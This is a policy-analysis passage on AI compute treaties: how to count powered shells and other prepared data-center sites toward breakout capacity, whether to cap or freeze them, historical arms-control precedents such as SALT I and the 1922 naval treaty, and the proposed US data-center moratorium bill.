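This example uses two invented countries and measures both sites and chips in gigawatts of IT power. Country A has 3 GW of powered shells and 5 GW of slower sites. It has enough chips in stock for 1 GW and receives enough for another 0.5 GW each month. Country B has 6 GW of shells and 10 GW of slower sites, but only enough chips for 0.2 GW, and receives enough for another 0.1 GW each month. In both countries, the shells can be ready in six months and the slower sites, which have power contracts, in eighteen.

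After six months, A has chips for 1 + (6 × 0.5) = 4 GW, but its shells can hold only 3 GW, so it adds 3 GW. B has 6 GW of shells but chips for only 0.2 + (6 × 0.1) = 0.8 GW, so it adds 0.8 GW. After 24 months, all the sites are ready. A has chips for 13 GW but room for only 8 GW, so it adds 8 GW. B has room for 16 GW but chips for only 2.6 GW, so it adds 2.6 GW.

| Counting rule | Country A | Country B | Higher count |
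|---|---|---|---|
| Zero until chips arrive | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| Full planned power | 8 GW | 16 GW | B |
| Power weighted by readiness stage | 3.5 GW | 7 GW | B |
| Installable in 6 months | 3 GW | 0.8 GW | A |
| Installable in 24 months | 8 GW | 2.6 GW | A |

B has twice as much planned power as A, but A has at least three times as much installable capacity. Changing the weight given to each stage would not alter B's two-to-one lead in site power, because B has exactly twice as much as A at every stage. A government that relied on site power, weighted or not, would therefore worry most about B, even though B could add the least capacity.

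Converting megawatts to chips can also reverse the ranking. If B's chips needed 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, like those at Horinger, and A's needed 1 kW, B's 16 GW would hold about 7.6 million H100-equivalents and A's 8 GW would hold 8 million. A would then rank first even if all planned power were counted. B's installable capacity after six months would fall from 800,000 H100-equivalents to about 380,000.

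A's lead in installable capacity is much larger than its lead in breakout time. Suppose each country starts a forbidden run in month six, using only its newly installed chips. With the 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, A would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 10 days and B in about 36. A would finish only about four weeks ahead, after both had waited six months for their shells. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, A would reach it in 14 minutes and B in 52, so they would break out at practically the same time. Installable capacity is more useful for judging how much training a party could do after it broke out, including repeated runs and much larger models.

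The figure for A may also be too high because the formula leaves out labor. To reach it, A would have to bring about five times as much power into use in six months as OpenAI's Abilene campus did in a similar period. If A had enough electricians and pipefitters for only a third of its shells, it would add 1 GW in six months, barely more than B would.

### Changing one input at a time

The ranking by installable capacity depends on inputs that are hard for outsiders to check. Each row below changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

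| Change | A, 6 months | B, 6 months | A, 24 months | B, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 GW | 0.8 GW | 8 GW | 2.6 GW |
| B has another 10 GW of powered shells | 3 GW | 0.8 GW | 8 GW | 2.6 GW |
| B has hidden chips for 1 GW | 3 GW | 1.8 GW | 8 GW | 3.6 GW |
| B imports chips for 3 GW at the start | 3 GW | 3.8 GW | 8 GW | 5.6 GW |
| B receives 0.4 GW of chips a month | 3 GW | 2.6 GW | 8 GW | 9.8 GW |
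| A has no equipment on order for its shells | 0 | 0.8 GW | 8 GW | 2.6 GW |

More buildings make no difference to B, because it cannot fill the ones it has. Under the rule that counts full planned power, the same 10 GW would raise B's count from 16 GW to 26 GW.

Hidden chips matter, but the amount in the table does not change the ranking. That amount is equivalent to about a million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that investigators could not trace on the order of a million chips worldwide. Even if B had all of those chips, and each was as fast as an H100, A would still be ahead. B would need about 2.2 GW of hidden chips to match A after six months.

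A single large import puts B ahead at six months, but not at 24, because by then A has finished its slower sites and has the chips to fill them. The 3 GW import in the table is about the size of the H200 shipment to China that the Council on Foreign Relations considered. With faster monthly deliveries, B is still behind after six months but ahead after 24. An agreement that used only one time window would miss one of these two changes.

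The last row depends on switchgear and cooling, not chips. If A has not ordered switchgear and cooling, its shells need 12 to 15 months instead of six, and its six-month count drops from 3 GW to zero. A could get the same result on paper by hiding equipment it already has.

It would help to publish each party's surplus chips or shells along with the count. After six months, A has 1 GW of chips without shells, so extra shells up to that amount would raise its capacity immediately. B has 5.2 GW of shells without chips, so extra chips up to that amount would do the same. Inspectors in A should look hardest for undeclared buildings and unusually fast construction, and those in B for chip imports and new chip production.

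## Capping or freezing prepared sites

A party could declare every prepared site it owns and still build more. Counting the sites toward its compute total would discourage this only if the total was already close to the limit. A cap or freeze would restrict the sites directly, so a party that decided to break out of the agreement would start with fewer or less complete sites.

### Five possible limits

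A ceiling on unused powered capacity would limit the power that a party's finished buildings could draw but do not use, for example to 1 GW. A ratio would instead limit unused capacity to a share of the party's running capacity, perhaps 10 percent. A freeze would stop new construction from a fixed date. A ban on fit-out would let owners finish buildings and connect them to the grid, but not install the equipment that AI servers need. A compulsory delay would make owners wait, perhaps for six months, between finishing a hall and putting chips in it.

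The table shows estimates of how much each limit would add to breakout time, based on the US build times given earlier. The estimates assume the party would otherwise have fitted-out halls one to three months from running chips. A site held at the power-contracted stage is 12 to 18 months from running chips, so holding it there adds 11 to 15 months.

| Limit | Stage at which it holds sites | Estimated months added |
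|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on unused powered capacity | Power contracted, for sites above the ceiling | 11–15 above the ceiling, none below it |
| Ratio of prepared to running capacity | Power contracted, for sites above the allowance | 11–15 above the allowance, none below it |
| Freeze on new construction | Power contracted or earlier, for sites where building has not begun | 11–15 or more for those sites, none for finished halls |
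| Ban on fit-out for AI chips | Powered shell | 3–4, or 11–12 if owners also may not store the equipment |
| Delay between completion and use | Fitted out without chips | None |

A required delay before chips can be brought to a finished site will not slow a party that has decided to break out, because that party will ignore it. The delay can still help inspectors, since any chips that arrive during it are a violation, but it is an expensive way to get that warning. At the rate in the Carnegie Endowment model, leaving a finished 100 MW site idle for six months costs about $275 million.

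The other estimates assume that sites are at the stage listed in the table. An owner could stop work a week before finishing a building, and a ceiling that covered only finished buildings would then add almost nothing. The ceiling should therefore apply from the day the roof is complete or the substation transformer arrives, whichever is earlier.

A ceiling also has to allow for ordinary vacancies. About 24 percent of the racks in China's Horinger New Area are reportedly empty. At the same vacancy rate, a country with 30 GW of data centers would have about 7 GW unused even if no one were holding capacity in reserve. If the ceiling were lower than that, owners could get under it by filling empty racks with old servers or cryptocurrency machines, then remove them later.

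The two invented countries in the counting example show how a ceiling and a ratio differ. Country A could install 3 GW of chips within six months and is short of shells. Country B has 6 GW of shells but could install only 0.8 GW of chips in that time because it is short of chips. A 1 GW ceiling on shells would reduce A's six-month capacity to 1 GW. B would have to give up 5 GW of shells, but its capacity would stay at 0.8 GW.

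Now suppose that A has 30 GW of running data centers and B has 3 GW. Under a 10 percent ratio, A could keep all its shells and B could keep 0.3 GW. The ratio would not affect A, the more capable country, but would cut B's capacity by more than half. It would also reward a party for running more chips, even though the agreement is meant to limit them.

The main choice in a freeze is whether owners may finish sites they have already started. In October 2026, Amazon alone was developing about three times as much capacity as it had in operation. If the freeze barred only new starts, some of the sites under development could still become powered shells years into the agreement. If it stopped all work, owners would be left with half-finished buildings and contracts they could not fulfil.

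A ban on fit-out avoids much of that waste, because owners can finish the building and the utility can finish the substation. If the ban also covered stored equipment, it would add nearly as many months as a freeze. But factories and ordinary data centers also use switchgear and chillers, so inspectors would struggle to decide which stocks were illegal.

### The 1972 freeze on missile silos

The United States and the Soviet Union tried a construction freeze in the Interim Agreement, which they signed on 26 May 1972. They intended the freeze to hold their long-range missile forces level for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

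The text, reproduced in *SALT I* (1972), contains three limits that resemble possible rules for data centers:

- Article I barred both sides from starting construction of additional fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972.
- Article II barred them from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones.
- Article III limited submarine launchers to those operational or under construction at signature, plus replacements for older launchers.

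The ban on new silos worked well because crews dig silos in the open over many months, where both countries' satellites could see them. Even so, a dispute arose in 1973, when the United States noticed new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile fields. Soviet officials said they were underground launch-control centers, and the United States eventually accepted this after further observation. Inspectors would face a similar question about a large plain building beside a substation, but they could settle it faster by going inside.

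The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was already putting three on its Minuteman III missiles. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union installed SS-19 missiles, with six warheads each, in existing silos. Both sides could therefore add warheads without building new silos. The *SALT TWO Joint Draft Text* (1975), a draft of the next treaty, has a separate article limiting missiles with multiple warheads.

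If a freeze on data centers limited only buildings or megawatts, computing capacity could still grow, because the same shells can hold more computing as chips improve. The parties could lower the megawatt cap over time to compensate, but they would need to agree on the schedule in advance, because the party with the better chips would have little reason to accept a cut later.

The ban on conversions was weaker than the ban on new silos. The Interim Agreement did not define a "heavy" missile, and the two governments settled on a definition only in the SALT II treaty of 1979. Meanwhile the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the agreement allowed modernisation within set dimensions for the launcher. A ban on "AI fit-out" without a technical definition would invite the same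 kind of dispute over what it covers. The definition could use power per rack, total IT power and the type of cooling, all of which an inspector can check.

### Merchant ships that could become warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with a problem closer to that of a powered shell, because a merchant ship has an ordinary use but a navy can convert it into a warship. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed it to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament", according to the preamble in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

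Article XIV barred peacetime preparations to install "warlike armaments" in merchant ships in order to convert them into warships, except that builders could strengthen decks to carry guns of up to six inches. The rule clearly covered preparations such as mountings for larger guns, but it was much less clear about a ship that might become an aircraft carrier. A tall space between decks is useful as a hangar, but it is not obviously an armament, and the builder can give a commercial reason for it.

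Japan had a strong reason to look for such ships because the treaty allowed it 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, while the United States and Britain had 135,000 tons each (Naval Gazing, 2018). Between 1933 and 1936, Japanese shipyards began three submarine tenders and two seaplane tenders that the navy could later convert into carriers. As tenders, they did not count toward the carrier limit, and Article XIV did not cover them because they were not merchant ships. The navy converted all five between 1940 and 1944.

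Japanese shipyards began the country's best-known convertible liners, the *Kashiwara Maru* and the *Izumo Maru*, in 1939. The navy paid about 60 percent of the cost, and the designs included stronger decks, extra height between decks and room for aircraft lifts. Article XIV might have covered these preparations, but the treaty had expired at the end of 1936. The navy bought the unfinished *Kashiwara Maru* in February 1941, and it entered service as the carrier *Jun'yō* in May 1942, about 15 months later.

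Conversions could also take much longer than planned. The navy expected to convert the tender *Taigei* in about three months, but the work took nearly a year, partly because of engine changes and bomb damage. A government that bases its estimate of its own breakout time on untested conversion plans could also underestimate how long it would take.

The tenders are the more useful warning for data centers. A rule that covered only commercial data centers would miss military buildings, and even one that covered all data centers would miss factories. It would be safer to define a prepared site by its power supply and physical features, regardless of its owner or stated purpose.

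The treaty also let the parties finish some half-built battleships and battlecruisers as aircraft carriers. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. This avoided scrapping expensive hulls, but it produced large carriers, two of which, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. An agreement that let owners finish half-built training sites for another purpose, such as running existing AI models, could likewise leave them with halls that are easy to convert back to training.

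### Why governments might want a cap

The most direct benefit of a cap or freeze is longer warning. If a party has to fit out its shells before it can use them, inspectors have several more months to see crews and equipment arrive. The other parties can use that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare to resume their own work.

A cap might also make cheating less attractive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and respond. This window is 12 months at the start of the pause, but shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It shrinks because the model assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more compute to use.

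A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and both countries have to pay for it. With the values Gan chose, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, that point would come after 10.9 months.

The effect is easier to calculate for two equally capable countries. Suppose that a secret program becomes decisive once it makes as much progress as a full-speed program would have made in the first 12 months. If it starts *d* months into the pause, the other country's response window is:

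window in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

After 24 months, the window is 3.9 months. Under the same equations, halving the growth rate of compute from the start of the pause would lengthen that window to 7.7 months. Stopping the growth would keep the window at about 17 months throughout the pause.

These figures support a cap only if buildings or power limit how fast compute grows. If chips are the limit, restricting buildings changes nothing in the model. Gan treats the payoffs as illustrative, so the exact dates mean little. In the main example, halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation from 18.9 to 31.8 months. A government with limited bargaining power might therefore do better to ask for cheaper and faster inspections than for a cap.

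A cap could also prevent a race to build prepared sites. Suppose one party builds 5 GW of powered shells for commercial reasons. The other cannot verify the motive, so it builds 5 GW as insurance, and the first then has a reason to build more. Both act lawfully but end up closer to breakout than either wanted. A cap on both parties would give each some assurance that it would not fall behind by holding back.

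However, negotiating a cap could itself start that race. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force in the years before the Interim Agreement, and had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles by the time the agreement froze the numbers. Data-center owners would have a similar incentive to start projects before a freeze. Setting the cut-off at the date talks are announced would reduce this incentive, but owners who had already signed contracts in good faith would demand compensation.

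Some people would go further and make compute limits the main way to slow AI. One commenter in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, preferred heavy limits on compute supply to "building tons of datacenters". They guessed that such limits alone might produce a delay of 15 to 30 years. That guess is about limits on total compute, including chips, and a cap on empty buildings would achieve only part of the delay.

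### Objections and replies

A cap could block buildings and power lines that are not meant for AI training. Hospitals, banks and online shops need data centers, and a new substation can also serve homes and factories. Stopping this investment would also contradict other policies. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, recommends support for clean on-site power and faster approval for data centers that meet criteria such as investing in the grid. Both measures would tend to increase the number of prepared sites.

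The cost of a cap depends heavily on the supply of chips. At the rate used above, delaying 1 GW of AI capacity by a year would cost about $5.5 billion, most of it in lost revenue from AI chips. If the agreement had already stopped the supply of chips, the halls would earn little of that revenue with or without a cap. The remaining cost would fall on non-AI uses. A ban on high-density fit-out would still allow most of those uses, and utilities could keep building lines and substations.

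A determined government could also get around a cap by installing a cluster in an existing factory and powering it with gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. If that takes four to six months, even a complete ban on prepared data centers would delay the government by only about three months compared with starting from a fitted-out hall. Under a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single small cluster is enough to exceed, three months is probably the longest delay that any of these limits on sites could achieve.

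This method would be much harder to repeat across several gigawatts, because rental turbines are scarce and every large site also needs switchgear, cooling and skilled crews. A cap could therefore still delay a large national program by close to a year. It would be more useful under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, where a party needs hundreds of megawatts to finish a run quickly. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a party using only 320 MW of newly filled sites would need 90 days for such a run, so a cap of about 320 MW would leave three months to respond after the chips started running.

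A cap also doesn't restrict the use of chips that a party already operates, since the party could start a forbidden training run on them without moving them. A cap matters more if the agreement puts chips into storage or if a party can obtain new ones.

A cap on shells can matter even for a country like B, which has many shells and few chips, because chip supplies can change much faster than buildings. If B imported enough chips for 3 GW, as in the earlier example, a 1 GW ceiling on its shells would hold its six-month capacity to 1 GW instead of 3.8 GW. The cap would protect against a change in export policy or the discovery of a hidden stockpile, but B would have to give up 5 GW of shells.

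Fairness is a difficult question, as it was in 1972. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written for the US government, explains that the United States had no plans to increase its land-based launchers. The freeze therefore restricted Soviet construction much more than American construction. In return, the Soviet Union kept more missiles than the United States. The US Congress disliked that inequality and asked the president to seek equal limits in the next treaty.

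A freeze would affect the United States and China unequally. It would stop more American projects if the United States was building faster, but it would preserve an American lead in running capacity. China could reasonably object that a freeze on power and buildings took away one of its advantages while leaving the American lead in chips. Equal ceilings on prepared sites would look fairer than a ratio, but they would require very different sacrifices. The parties might need to trade a cap on shells for limits on chip stocks or chip production, so that each gave up some of the input it had more of.

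### The US bill to halt construction

The moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the clearest current proposal to halt data-center construction on safety grounds. When they announced it in March 2026, Sanders described a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Its other grounds include jobs, electricity prices and pollution.

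The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers some sites without chips. A facility counts as an AI data center if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it has a maximum capacity above 20 MW and meets either of these tests:

- its design or equipment can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack;
- its design or equipment includes liquid cooling for the hardware.

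An empty hall above 20 MW with liquid cooling would therefore qualify, and so would an unfinished shell whose plans show racks of 20 kW or more. The bill would halt construction and upgrades already under way as well as block new ones, so unlike the 1972 freeze on silos, it would cover half-built sites.

How it would treat the other readiness stages is less clear:

| Readiness stage | Likely effect of the bill |
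|---|---|
| Land held | No ban on buying or optioning land |
| Permitted | Permits remain possible, but building a covered site is not |
| Power contracted | No ban on the contract, but building a covered site is not allowed |
| Powered shell | Fit-out barred if the design or equipment meets the definition |
| Fitted out without chips | Installing chips probably counts as upgrading, but the bill does not define the word |

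The bill requires quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its agreements on land and utilities. A bare plot probably falls outside the definition of an AI data center because it has no building or equipment, so the reports would then leave out most land banks.

An owner could also try to design around the thresholds. Two older air-cooled servers with eight H100 chips each draw about 16 kW together, so a rack holding both would stay below the 20 kW limit. A large air-cooled shell designed for such racks would escape the definition until someone used it for AI at scale. A 20 MW site would also escape the definition. With some of its power going to cooling, it could hold about 15,400 H100-equivalents and complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days, though a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about five years.

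The bill would give the energy secretary useful powers to issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. But it could not stop those countries from building with chips they already had or made themselves, so this national freeze would not be a substitute for an agreement.

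Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had described the legislation as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House bill will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

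Other measures are narrower. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of another bill, by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development but lists no halt to data-center construction. Local governments can also act on their own. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, which covers the temporary Texas pause, also reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new data-center applications. Such pauses stop new sites from getting permits but do not affect finished shells.

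The US think tank IFP, by contrast, recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America. It also wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China. Governments can do both, but each shell built before an agreement makes a later cap more expensive to accept.

### Keeping enough capacity to resume

A party may want to keep some prepared sites in case the agreement lifts its limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the training limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

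A known end date gives companies a reason to prepare. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could use the final period to get ready for faster development, and that the limits might have to cover such preparation. Britain prepared in this way under the 1930 London treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. In Article 1, the parties agreed not to begin building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. On 1 January 1937, the first day after the freeze, British shipyards laid the keels of two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*. This was lawful, but possible only because the navy had finished much of the design work beforehand.

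In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a row of fitted-out halls in the last month before expiry. A cap that stayed in force until the final day would prevent that. It would also make the agreement easier for governments to renew, because companies would have spent less in anticipation of its end.

Resuming large training runs gradually would require few empty sites. Finke expects the training limit to rise in steps rather than be lifted all at once. If the agreement raised the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, an existing 100 MW data center could complete a run at the new limit in about three days. Parties that had kept their chips running under inspection could use their existing data centers and would not need a reserve of shells.

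The case for a reserve is stronger if the parties have stored or dismantled their chips. Even then, they could keep land, permits and power contracts instead of finished halls, whose cooling equipment might not suit later chips. Most sites with contracted power would have time to prepare if the organisation announced each increase at least 18 months in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest that limits might remain until alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, has a years-long record of success. A halt that long would leave plenty of time to plan.

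The parties might need to respond faster to a threat from outside the agreement. Finke imagines a nonmember country that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. Since the fastest known build took about four months, Finke recommends letting parties withdraw with four months' notice. A powered shell with its equipment in storage takes five to six months to bring into use, which would be slightly too late. A fitted-out hall would be ready in time, but the parties could also use the monitored chips they already run. The threat therefore justifies keeping fitted-out halls in reserve mainly if the agreement has taken chips out of service.

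The notice period also affects how strict the limit on fit-out should be. With four months' notice, a party with fitted-out halls could install its chips and start training on the day it left. A party with only powered shells would need one or two months after leaving, even if it began fit-out when it gave notice. With the twelve months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose, both parties would be ready before the notice ran out. The treaty should therefore state that its limits on fit-out and chip deliveries apply until the withdrawal takes effect.
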